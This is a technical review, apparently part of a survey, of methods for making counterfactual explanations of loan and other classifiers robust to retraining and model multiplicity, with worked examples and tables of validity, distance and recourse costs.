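Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compared sparse counterfactuals, which are as close to the person as possible, with data-support counterfactuals, which must also be realistic. One of their two sparse methods searches outwards from the person in growing spheres, and the other uses integer programming and works only for linear models. Their own data-support method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and reconstructs it, then searches among those numbers so that its results resemble real records.

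The experiments used two credit datasets, one with 10 features and the other, HELOC, with 23 features and 8,291 complete records of home-equity credit applications. Each test generated counterfactuals for one model and counted how many still worked under others. Some of the other models were of the same type as the original, with error rates within about 5 percentage points of its own. Others were of a different type, so counterfactuals for a linear model were tested on a random forest, or the reverse. The data-support method did better in every comparison except the move from random forests to linear models on HELOC, but its counterfactuals required people to make larger changes on both datasets.

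One rejected applicant had made three payments 30–59 days late and four more than 90 days late. The sphere search's suggestions included −0.13 property loans. The integer program reduced the payments 30–59 days late to two, but raised those 60–89 days late from zero to two. The autoencoder method removed all the late payments and raised income from 2,700 to 2,754. Many models would probably approve that profile, but the applicant can't undo past late payments.

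Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the expected size of the change needed to satisfy two models at once. The limit grows with the average gap between the models' scores for people whom at least one of them rejects. Overall accuracy doesn't enter the limit directly, so satisfying two models with equally low error rates may still require a large change.

Another of their results states that, for one fixed model and a perfect generator of realistic records, a realistic counterfactual is less than twice as far from the original record as the nearest counterfactual. The loan example contradicts this, because under the savings rule the nearest counterfactual is at distance 3 and the nearest realistic one is at 6.71. The proof works only if the realistic record closest to the nearest counterfactual also gets the new decision. Here that record has an income of 31.2 and savings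 of 15.6, and the savings rule rejects it.

### Votes as evidence about the next model

Disagreement within a varied ensemble can be used to estimate whether a counterfactual will survive retraining. Suppose a bank trains 40 versions of its model on resampled data and will produce its next model in the same way. If 38 of the 40 approve a counterfactual, the estimated chance that the next model will approve it is 95%. If all 40 approve it, the chance is at least 93%, with 95% confidence. Forty copies of one model would always agree, so their agreement would be no evidence of what a retrained model would decide.

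These figures hold for a counterfactual chosen before anyone looks at the votes. A search for the closest input with enough votes tends to find inputs that these particular models vote for more often than other models would, so the true chance is lower.

### Random forests retrained on the same data

A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the records, with a random choice of features at each split, so training twice on the same data gives two different forests. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, measured how often the nearest counterfactual for one forest was still valid for a second. They used an exact search, so the counterfactuals that failed can't be blamed on a poor search method.

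| Dataset | Features | Continuous features | Valid after retraining, 100 trees | Valid after retraining, 400 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (repeat offending) | 5 | 0 | 92% | 92% |
| Phishing | 30 | 0 | 80% | 89% |
| Adult (income) | 11 | 2 | 62% | 59% |
| Student performance | 30 | 0 | 39% | 53% |
| German credit | 9 | 1 | 35% | 47% |
| Online news | 47 | 37 | 32% | 49% |
| Credit card default | 14 | 0 | 27% | 39% |
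| Spambase | 57 | 57 | 17% | 24% |

Larger forests help only a little, because the nearest counterfactual still needs just half of the votes. If each new tree approved it with probability one half, a new forest would approve it about half the time. Most of the figures are lower, presumably because the search favours points where an unusually large share of the first forest's trees voted to approve.

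Forel and colleagues therefore add a probability constraint. For a chosen robustness target 1 − α, the counterfactual x must satisfy

P(at least half of a new forest's trees approve x) ≥ 1 − α.

The trees are trained independently and in the same way, so each new tree approves x with the same probability p(x), and the number of approvals follows a binomial distribution. The constraint holds whenever p(x) reaches a threshold that depends only on α and the number of trees. Nobody knows p(x), but the share of the existing trees that approve x is an estimate of it. The search then only has to demand more votes. With 100 trees, it needs about 57 votes for a target of 90%, 59 for 95% and 62 for 99%. With 400 trees, a target of 90% takes about 53% of the votes, since large forests differ less from one another. (A share of 57% is enough only because the next model is a whole forest. A single new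 tree would approve the same input just 57% of the time.)

The raised threshold met the chosen targets on seven of the eight datasets. Spambase needed an additional margin to allow for error in the estimate of p(x). In another test, the second forest's training data also included new records, a fifth of the whole dataset. Without the margin, the threshold then missed the target on Spambase and on the two smallest datasets (395 and 1,000 records). Adding the margin again corrected this. Forel and colleagues call the increase in distance small and suggest a target of 80% as a reasonable compromise.

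They also tested whether realism alone was enough, using two methods that keep counterfactuals close to the training data. Both increased the distance, but neither made the counterfactuals reliably valid. This seems to conflict with the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues. One possible reason is that an exact search stops as soon as it meets its constraints, so it finds a realistic input with barely half of the votes, while the autoencoder method may end up well past the boundary.

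#### Why some datasets give less reliable advice

Counterfactuals were more robust on datasets with a few dominant features than on those with many important ones. The total number of features matters less, since Phishing and the student data both have 30. Forel and colleagues also point to feature type. A yes/no feature can change only by a whole step, which may move the input well past the decision boundary, whereas a continuous feature can change just enough to reach it. But only 27% of counterfactuals survived on the credit card data, which has no continuous features. Eight datasets are too few to separate these causes.

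Spreading a decision over many features can make it harder to reverse by changing a few of them, but advice on how to reverse it may then depend more on chance differences in training.

#### What the theory guarantees

Forel and colleagues prove a guarantee for ensembles whose members each approve a convex region, such as forests of trees with a single split. It requires all the members to approve the counterfactual. With k features, all continuous, and N members, the probability that a unanimously approved counterfactual misses the target is at most

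exp(k × (log(1/α) + α) − α × N / 2).

For five features and a target of 90%, bringing this down to 5% takes 301 trees. With five yes/no features as well, the general version of the formula requires more than 9,200 trees. The trees in the experiments had up to four levels of splits, so their regions may not be convex and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Sampling around a counterfactual in one network

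Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, need only one model to search for a counterfactual. They draw k random points around the counterfactual x, from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and compute

R = average of (m(xᵢ) − γ × distance from x to xᵢ),

where m is the old model's output between 0 and 1, with approval at 0.5, and γ limits how fast any new model's output can change per unit of L2 distance. R is high when the model is confident of approval throughout the neighbourhood. If M is the new model and γₘ is the corresponding limit for the old one, then under certain assumptions

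P(M(x) ≥ R − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−k × ε² / (8 × (γₘ + γ)² × σ²)).

So if R − ε is at least 0.5, the new model very probably approves x.

The guarantee is hard to use. In the experiments, σ was 0.1 and each feature ran from 0 to 1. With 23 features, the sampled points lie about 0.47 from x on average. Even if the old model gives approval a probability of 1 everywhere, R is at most 1 − 0.47 × γ, which is below 0.5 once γ exceeds about 1.05. The value of γ is also often unknown, so Hamman and colleagues replace the penalty with the difference between m(x) and m(xᵢ). They acknowledge that this version lacks the guarantee.

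The theorem's assumptions are also strong. It requires the average output around x to differ by less than ε/2 between the old model and every possible new one, which comes close to assuming the result. Drawing more points raises the stated probability towards 1, but it doesn't make the bank's next model more likely to meet that condition.

Their experiments don't depend on the theorem. They trained 50 new networks from different random starting weights and checked the counterfactuals on each. Each cell below gives the L1 distance, then the share of counterfactuals that remained valid. The third dataset contains fetal heart recordings.

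| Method | HELOC | German credit | Fetal heart data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 0.40, 38.8% | 1.42, 58.8% | 0.21, 74.6% |
| Nearest, then moved until it passes the sampling test | 1.02, 98.2% | 4.81, 98.0% | 1.11, 100% |
| Stable Neighbor Search, an earlier method | 1.20, 98.0% | 5.71, 97.5% | 3.34, 100% |
| Nearest real record | 1.91, 51.1% | 7.05, 95.3% | 0.39, 70.5% |
| Nearest real record that passes the sampling test | 2.50, 84.0% | 10.13, 100% | 2.22, 100% |

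The sampling test raises validity to at least 98% when the search can move the counterfactual freely. Hamman and colleagues write that this doesn't significantly increase the cost, but the distance grows by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3. Results were similar when the new networks also trained without a random 1% of the data.

The nearest real record on HELOC remained valid under only about half of the networks, so even a counterfactual taken from the data can be unreliable. The HELOC results also cast doubt on another assumption of the theorem, that the new models' outputs at any point average to the old output there. Under L2 distance, only 13.5% of the nearest counterfactuals stayed valid. The nearest counterfactuals have an old output close to 0.5, so far more of them would normally stay valid if the new outputs were centred on the old one. The search had probably again picked points where one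 particular model gave higher outputs than other models would.

### Searching on several models at once

Kinjo's method trains many models, keeps the few with the lowest test error, and searches for counterfactuals using all of them together. It considers inputs within a fixed distance of the person's own and measures each model's loss, the gap between its prediction and the desired outcome. A genetic algorithm approximates the Pareto front, which is the set of inputs for which no other permitted input has an equal or lower loss under every model and a lower loss under at least one. The user picks from this set. The method also works for numerical predictions and can hold fixed any feature the person can't change.

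The multi-objective search can improve one model's prediction at another's expense. Kinjo argues that minimising a weighted sum of the losses may do this, while the multi-objective search prevents it by definition. But a Pareto front includes the best options for each single model, even if some of them are bad for the others. It also includes any input that minimises a weighted sum with positive weights. To protect the user, the search would need a further condition that no model's loss may rise above its starting value.

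Even that condition wouldn't guarantee a favourable decision from every model. In the loan example, satisfying both rules takes a change of 6.71, so if the search allows a distance of only 6, every option on the front fails at least one rule. The front still shows the applicant how close she can get to satisfying one rule before she falls further short of the other, a trade-off that a single weighted sum would hide.

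### Agreement as an adjustable setting

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* presents CROCE, which uses an ensemble to train a generative model. It first trains 40 models on resampled data. For each training record, it computes the consensus s, the average probability that the models assign to the favourable class. It then trains a normalizing flow, a type of generative network, to estimate how densely records lie around any point for each level of consensus.

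To find a counterfactual x′ for a person x, the program minimises

L1 distance from x to x′ + w × max(0, τ − log p(x′ | s)),

where p(x′ | s) is the density at consensus s, τ is the density required and w is the weight of that requirement. The search can choose any s between a setting γ and 1. (This γ has nothing to do with the limit in Hamman and colleagues' theorem.) The bank can raise γ to get safer but more distant counterfactuals without retraining anything.

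The paper describes γ both as the smallest acceptable average probability and as the smallest share of models that must agree, but these can differ. If 16 of 40 models give a probability of 1 and the other 24 give just under 0.5, the average is almost 0.7, but only 40% of the models predict approval.

The tests covered three datasets and two types of classifier, neural networks and logistic regression. The table shows the results on HELOC under the harder of two tests, which used 30 new models trained on separate data from the same source. PPCEF is a similar generative method without the ensemble. RobX checks one model's outputs around the counterfactual, much like Hamman and colleagues' method, and BetaRCE queries an ensemble for every candidate.

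| Method | Network: L1 distance | Network: validity | Logistic regression: L1 distance | Logistic regression: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 1.79 | 65.4% | 1.80 | 41.7% |
| BetaRCE | 1.86 | 79.2% | 2.70 | 90.3% |
| RobX, cautious setting | 3.35 | 96.8% | 4.68 | 99.6% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 2.20 | 92.9% | 3.38 | 99.9% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.8 | 2.56 | 96.6% | 4.41 | 100% |

Many of PPCEF's counterfactuals failed even though they are realistic, which again shows that realism alone is not enough. CROCE's are further from the original points, so distance could explain part of its advantage. But a variant with a lower weight w, and γ at 0.7, reached a validity of 88.4% for the network at a distance of 1.62. It moved people less far than PPCEF and kept more of its counterfactuals valid. This is the best evidence in these studies that agreement among varied models helps to find a better direction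 as well as a safer distance.

At the top of the range, further gains in validity require much larger distances. For the HELOC network, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased validity from 92.9% to 97.7% and distance by almost half. On the smaller diabetes dataset, CROCE with γ at 0.7 and BetaRCE produced counterfactuals for the network at about the same distance, with validities of 90.2% and 85.5% respectively. This difference in validity is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

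### When the models disagree about the applicant

The methods so far start from a clear rejection. Competing models may also disagree about whether to reject a person, and a simple majority vote can then leave her without usable advice. If three of five models reject an applicant, the majority decision is to reject her, but each of those three may produce a counterfactual that the other two rejecting models still reject.

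*Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling* (Jiang et al., 2023) addresses this by treating models and counterfactuals as arguments that can support or attack one another. Two models conflict if they give the person different decisions, and a model conflicts with a counterfactual that doesn't work for it. The method aims to select a group of models that agree on the decision and accept each other's counterfactuals. In the example, the three rejecting models can't form such a group, but the two approving ones may. If the largest consistent group decides, the applicant gets the loan, so requiring consistent advice can overrule the majority vote. Kinjo notes that the approach is limited to classification.

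Another option is to give no answer. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, train many models from random starting conditions and apply a statistical test to their votes. The ensemble abstains if the lead is too small to rule out chance. With 20 models and a standard 5% test, it gives a decision only when at least 15 models agree. Two ensembles built this way will rarely give the same person opposite decisions, though one may abstain where the other decides.

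When an ensemble can abstain, a counterfactual must win enough votes to produce a decision. If that takes 15 of 20 votes, an applicant who follows advice that wins only 14 gets no decision. This requirement resembles the raised threshold for random forests, except that the ensemble applies it to every decision, not only to the search for advice.

### Changes that the ensemble doesn't cover

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* acknowledges that its protection may fail if the actual change lies outside the variation in the ensemble, and it leaves a formal guarantee for future work. Suppose 40 models trained on resampled data from good years all approve incomes of 36 thousand euros. If the bank retrains on new defaults after a recession and then requires 38 thousand, a counterfactual of 36 thousand fails even though all 40 models accepted it.

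The CROCE experiments don't test a change of this kind, because all the new models used training data from the same source. They also compared only models of the same type, either networks or logistic regressions, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues tested counterfactuals across model types. No method can cover every change because, as Hamman and colleagues point out, for any counterfactual someone could build a model that is almost identical to the old one but rejects exactly that input.

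A bank can add models trained for a recession to the ensemble. The applicant would then have to aim for 38 thousand euros from the start, even if the recession never came.

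## Measured costs in accuracy, recourse and length of explanation

Even when nothing goes wrong, a bank that makes its decisions harder to flip may judge fewer applicants correctly, and the applicants it rejects may have to make larger changes or change more things before it approves them. Researchers disagree most about accuracy, because it is unclear whether the loss comes from the data or from how people train classifiers.

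### A conflict built into the data

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example is labelled +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of many weak features equals a small number η times the label, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, so it is almost useless by itself.

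Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Their average has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time, so it predicts the label better than the strong feature does. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can turn each 0.03 into −0.03. The average then has the same sign as the label only 0.1% of the time.

A classifier could side with the strong feature whenever it contradicts the average, but this costs accuracy on unaltered data. There, the two disagree in about 5% of cases, and the average is nearly always right. Under attack, they disagree in about 95% of cases, and the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot tell the two situations apart. If it sides with the strong feature in a fifth of all disagreements, it gets about 1% of the unaltered examples wrong and 19% of the attacked ones right. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p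 and the classifier's error rate on unaltered data is δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures. More training data would not raise these limits, since they come from the data distribution.

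The more accurate classifier is also the more diverse one, since it uses 10,000 features instead of one. As with other averaged scores, this diversity protects it only against an attacker who alters a few features. Such an attacker can flip the single-feature classifier by changing the strong feature, but needs 75 changes of size 4 to flip the average on a typical example. The average is therefore both more accurate and harder for this attacker to flip, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the kind of attack as well as the data.

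Combining several ordinary classifiers doesn't resolve the conflict, because ordinary training leads all of them to the same weak features, even on separate samples.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier was robust if it used only the features that correlate fairly well with the label, and adding more features raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. Adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered digits when there were few training examples, but the improvement shrank as data was added, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy.

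*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in this example doesn't produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition, though it grants that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. The objection has some force, because in the version with 10,000 weak features, a typical altered input is more than three million times as likely to have the opposite label as its original one. Anyone who knew how the data arise would therefore change the label too. Changing it would be a mistake if the altered input reflects a lie on a form rather than a real change in circumstances.

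### Well-separated classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" for neural networks and image classification. If any two examples from different classes are more than 2r apart, a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest example classifies every example correctly, and no change smaller than r to an example alters its label. If real images are this well separated, a loss of accuracy must come from the training method. The paper acknowledges that images from different classes may lie close together somewhere in the full distribution, but argues that such pairs are probably too rare to appear in a test set.

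Data generated with Tsipras and colleagues' recipe would also pass this check. With 10,000 noisy features, two examples almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, and resisting a shift of 0.06 requires a gap of only 0.12. The nearest-example rule would therefore be accurate and robust on any sample of realistic size, but no rule can be both on new examples from the same source. So separation within a sample does not show that a classifier can learn to be accurate and robust on new data.

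Human vision is perhaps better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because people recognise objects despite small changes to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. A model trained to ignore those features would lose that advantage.

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' three-member ensembles on unaltered CIFAR10 images by almost 17 percentage points. Neither side of the dispute denies such gaps, but they disagree about whether better training could close them.

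### Recourse when rejections are harder to flip

Training that makes a rejection harder to flip also makes recourse more difficult, unless it protects only features that honest applicants would not change.

For linear classifiers, the effect of adversarial training is easy to write down. If an attacker can shift each feature by up to ε, the worst shift lowers the margin y × (w · x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises the usual loss on

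y × (w · x) − ε × Σ |wⱼ|.

Like other penalties on the sum of the weights, this one tends to push many weights to zero. A rejected applicant may then have fewer features through which she can improve her score.

*On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* reports tests on German credit records, the Adult income data and the COMPAS data on repeat offending. The researchers trained logistic regressions and small neural networks with attack radii from 0 to 0.3, and searched for counterfactuals with several explainers, including Wachter and colleagues' method, the growing-spheres search and Pawelczyk and colleagues' autoencoder method. Adversarially trained networks always required larger changes to a person's features for recourse than ordinary networks did, and the difference grew with the attack radius. On the Adult data, the difference stayed about the same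 in deeper or wider networks.

They also measured how often the explainers found a counterfactual that the current model accepted. On average, this rate fell to zero once the training radius exceeded 0.2. The explainers had a limited search budget, so they would fail more often when counterfactuals were further away, and a failed search doesn't prove that recourse is impossible. A large training radius can also lead a classifier to give everyone the same answer, in which case no counterfactual exists.

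The evidence that robust classifiers make recourse more costly comes from the paper's experiments. Its theorems only limit how far the cost of recourse can differ between robust and non-robust classifiers, in either direction, so they don't show which is higher.

#### Training radii that differ between people

*Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu, 2023) attributes the higher recourse costs of adversarial training to its fixed radius. Suppose an applicant is €500 short of approval, and the bank retrains its model to make every decision withstand changes of up to €2,000. If the training succeeds perfectly, no rejected applicant can gain approval with a change of less than €2,000, so her cost at least quadruples.

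Adaptive methods choose a separate radius for each training example. One of them enlarges an example's radius after each failed attack and shrinks it after each successful one. Another, max-margin training, minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β × Σ loss(x),

where the first sum runs over the examples that the model classifies correctly and the second over the rest. Here d(x) is the distance from an example to the decision boundary, and β sets the balance between the two sums. The method pushes the boundary away from correctly classified examples until they are d_max from it, and uses the ordinary loss on the others.

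Hardy and colleagues tested both methods on the Adult data, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit, which covers 150,000 borrowers. They computed counterfactuals for 1,000 rejected people per model. With both methods, people needed smaller changes to reverse a rejection than with fixed-radius training, and the counterfactuals they examined were closer to real people with favourable decisions. But only max-margin training kept the changes as small as they were for an ordinary network, so the paper's title fits that method better than adaptive training in general. Max-margin training also left accuracy about the same, whereas the other adaptive method reduced it about as much as training with a fixed radius between 0.05 and 0.1.

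Recourse was easier with max-margin training than with fixed-radius training, but max-margin training improved robustness only moderately. Fixed-radius training was considerably more robust within its chosen radius, though its robustness fell faster beyond it.

Hardy and colleagues call it unintuitive that max-margin training improved robustness without making recourse harder. The result is more puzzling because distances to the decision boundary under max-margin training closely matched those of the ordinary network. An attack's success rate at a given radius is the share of people whose boundary lies within that radius, so if the distances match, the success rates should match too, unless the two measurements cover different people. The extra robustness may have gone mainly to favourable decisions. The attacks covered the whole test set, while recourse was measured only for rejected people,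 and 93% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit have the favourable label.

#### Recourse with a safety margin

Recourse that requires the least effort can fail if the applicant's own figures are even slightly wrong. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) shows that a safety margin is easier to provide when the classifier relies more on features people can change.

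The bank's first rule, which approves a loan when 4 × income + 3 × savings reaches 200, shows why. The rejected applicant is 35 points short. If only her income can change, she needs €8,750 more. If each of her figures may be €1,000 too high, she could be another 7 points short, so she needs €10,500 more to be sure of approval. If savings had a weight of 1 instead of 3, with the threshold adjusted to keep her 35 points short, the errors could lower her score by only 5 points, and €10,000 more would be enough. The safety margin shrinks from €1,750 to €1,250 because an error in her savings, which she can't change, now affects her score less.

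Protection against model changes adds a similar margin. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) search for recourse that still works after the worst model change within a set limit. They prove a bound on how much more an applicant must change to get this protection. If each of the bank's two weights may fall by up to 0.1, the applicant needs about €10,130 more income instead of €8,750.

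The margins have varied more widely in experiments. Forel and colleagues called theirs small, but distances grew by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 in Hamman and colleagues' tests. Jiang and colleagues note that exact optimisation gives stronger guarantees for neural networks than Upadhyay and colleagues' gradient-based search, but takes more computation.

### Longer lists of changes

Each separate reason for a rejection adds at least one change the applicant has to make. If a bank requires a minimum income, minimum savings and a permanent job, honest advice to someone who meets none of these requirements has to include all three.

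Counterfactual explanations for ordinary classifiers can often be short, since changing one feature can be enough to reverse a decision. Classifiers built to resist such changes need longer explanations. On the Weather data, the median certificate for feature partition aggregation was four features, so a counterfactual for at least half of the test inputs has to change five or more.

The classifier can still become simpler. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measures the complexity of an explanation by the number of distinct simple rules a classifier combines. As the noise setting used in training increased, the paper's classifier became more robust and used fewer rules, but became less accurate. A classifier with fewer rules is easier to describe to a customer, even if reversing one of its decisions takes several changes.

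### When a sturdier counterfactual repays its cost

Virgolin and Fracaros (2023), in *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, studied what happens when people's plans go wrong while they are following a counterfactual. A setback can affect a feature that the person is trying to change, as when someone saves less than planned, or one that was supposed to stay the same, such as marital status.

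They illustrate the problem with a heart patient who can take only one of two treatments. Treating a vitamin deficiency takes 3 units of effort, but a setback could add 2.5. Treating blood pressure takes 4, and a setback could add 1. The vitamin treatment takes less effort if all goes well, but its worst case is 5.5 units, compared with 5 for the blood pressure treatment. Their method minimizes worst-case effort, so it picks the blood pressure treatment.

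Choosing by the worst case is cautious. If a full setback happens with probability q and there is otherwise no setback, the average costs are 3 + 2.5q for vitamins and 4 + q for blood pressure. Blood pressure has the lower average cost only if q exceeds two thirds.

For features that should stay the same, checking only the largest disturbance isn't enough, because a smaller one may do more harm. Virgolin and Fracaros therefore sample 64 disturbances around each candidate and penalise candidates that no longer get the new decision under many of them.

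The experiments used random forests and neural networks on five datasets, covering credit risk, income, house prices, worker productivity and repeat offending. Realistic disturbances were specified by hand for each dataset. For example, savings could end up 10% above or below the plan, and court delays could make a defendant up to two years older.

An ordinary search rarely found robust counterfactuals by luck, though this varied a good deal. With random forests, its results nearly matched those of the search that allowed for setbacks in 84% of cases on house prices but only 4% on income. The costs, relative to an ordinary counterfactual that nothing disturbs, were as follows:

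| | No disturbance | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary counterfactual | 1 | generally 5–10, at worst over 100 |
| Robust counterfactual | 1–7 | often much lower than for an ordinary one |

A robust counterfactual therefore has a lower average cost than an ordinary one only when disturbances are likely enough. Suppose the robust one costs 2 whether or not it is disturbed, while the ordinary one costs 1 if undisturbed and 6 if disturbed. The robust one then costs less on average if the chance of a disturbance is above one in five. If the robust one costs 5 instead, the chance has to be above four in five.

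The largest multiples in the table should be read with caution. The stated cost of a change is half the average scaled change per feature plus half the share of features changed. By this formula, if all values stay within their normal range, a setback confined to the features a person is already changing can at most triple her total cost. Yet on the income data, setbacks of this kind raised the cost more than a hundredfold. The charts may use a different measure of cost, or the setbacks may have been larger than the formula suggests.

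Robust counterfactuals also tended to change more features. The increase was below 10% of all features (about one feature) for house prices with random forests, and reached 30% (about three) for repeat offending with neural networks. The number did not increase on the credit data. Virgolin and Fracaros suggest giving more weight to the number of changed features during the search if the lists of changes become too long.

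A person can always make up for a setback in a feature they are already changing by putting in more effort. A disturbance to another feature may be irreversible, since a defendant who has aged two years cannot become younger. On the data about repeat offending, such disturbances often put the original counterfactual out of reach unless the search for counterfactuals had allowed for them. Someone given several different counterfactuals might still be able to follow another, but the experiments tested only whether people could reach the original one.

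### Images, where a longer distance can help

A loan applicant who follows a counterfactual has to make the changes it describes, so a more distant counterfactual takes more effort. Nobody has to follow a counterfactual image, and a larger change may even be better. If the nearest counterfactual to a photograph differs only by changes too small to see, a viewer learns little from it about what the classifier uses.

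Tsipras and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to changes that people also ignore, which leaves it with features people can recognise. In their comparisons, the pixels that most influenced a robust network's loss matched visible parts of the object much more closely than those in an ordinary network. Robust networks also produced clean transitions between images of different classes, similar to those from networks designed to generate images.

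*On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* cites Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), who found that the features with the largest gradients were reliably the most important ones for robust networks but not for ordinary ones. This evidence concerns gradients and transitions between images, so it supports the idea of clearer counterfactuals only indirectly. It also comes from robust training, so it doesn't show that combining varied models would have the same effect.

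### Costs by form of diversity

The figures below come from different datasets and comparisons, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A dash means there is no comparable figure. Adversarial training is included as a reference point.

| Method | Accuracy on unaltered data | Distance to the counterfactual | Features to change | Computing time | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m separate reasons for a decision | – | – | At least m | – | – |
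| Features divided among members, CIFAR10 | 62.4%, against 95.4% for one undefended model | – | At least 14 pixels for half of the images | 7 milliseconds per certificate; training about ten times as long as for randomized ablation | – |
| Three members trained to differ (DVERGE), CIFAR10 | 91.3%, against 93.9% with ordinary training | – | – | – | – |
| Pool of near-optimal models | Loss up to 1.8 times the lowest in some tests | – | – | – | 2 to 120 trees before reconstruction of the training data passed a chosen limit |
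| Five counterfactuals per person, diabetes data | Unchanged | 1.13 on average, against 1.83 with DiCE | – | 0.02 seconds, against 73 with DiCE | – |
| Counterfactuals accepted by many models (CROCE, γ = 0.7), HELOC network | Unchanged | 2.20, against 1.79 for a similar method without the ensemble | – | 40 extra models to train | – |
| Adversarial training of three members, CIFAR10 | 77.2%, against 93.9% with ordinary training | – | – | – | – |
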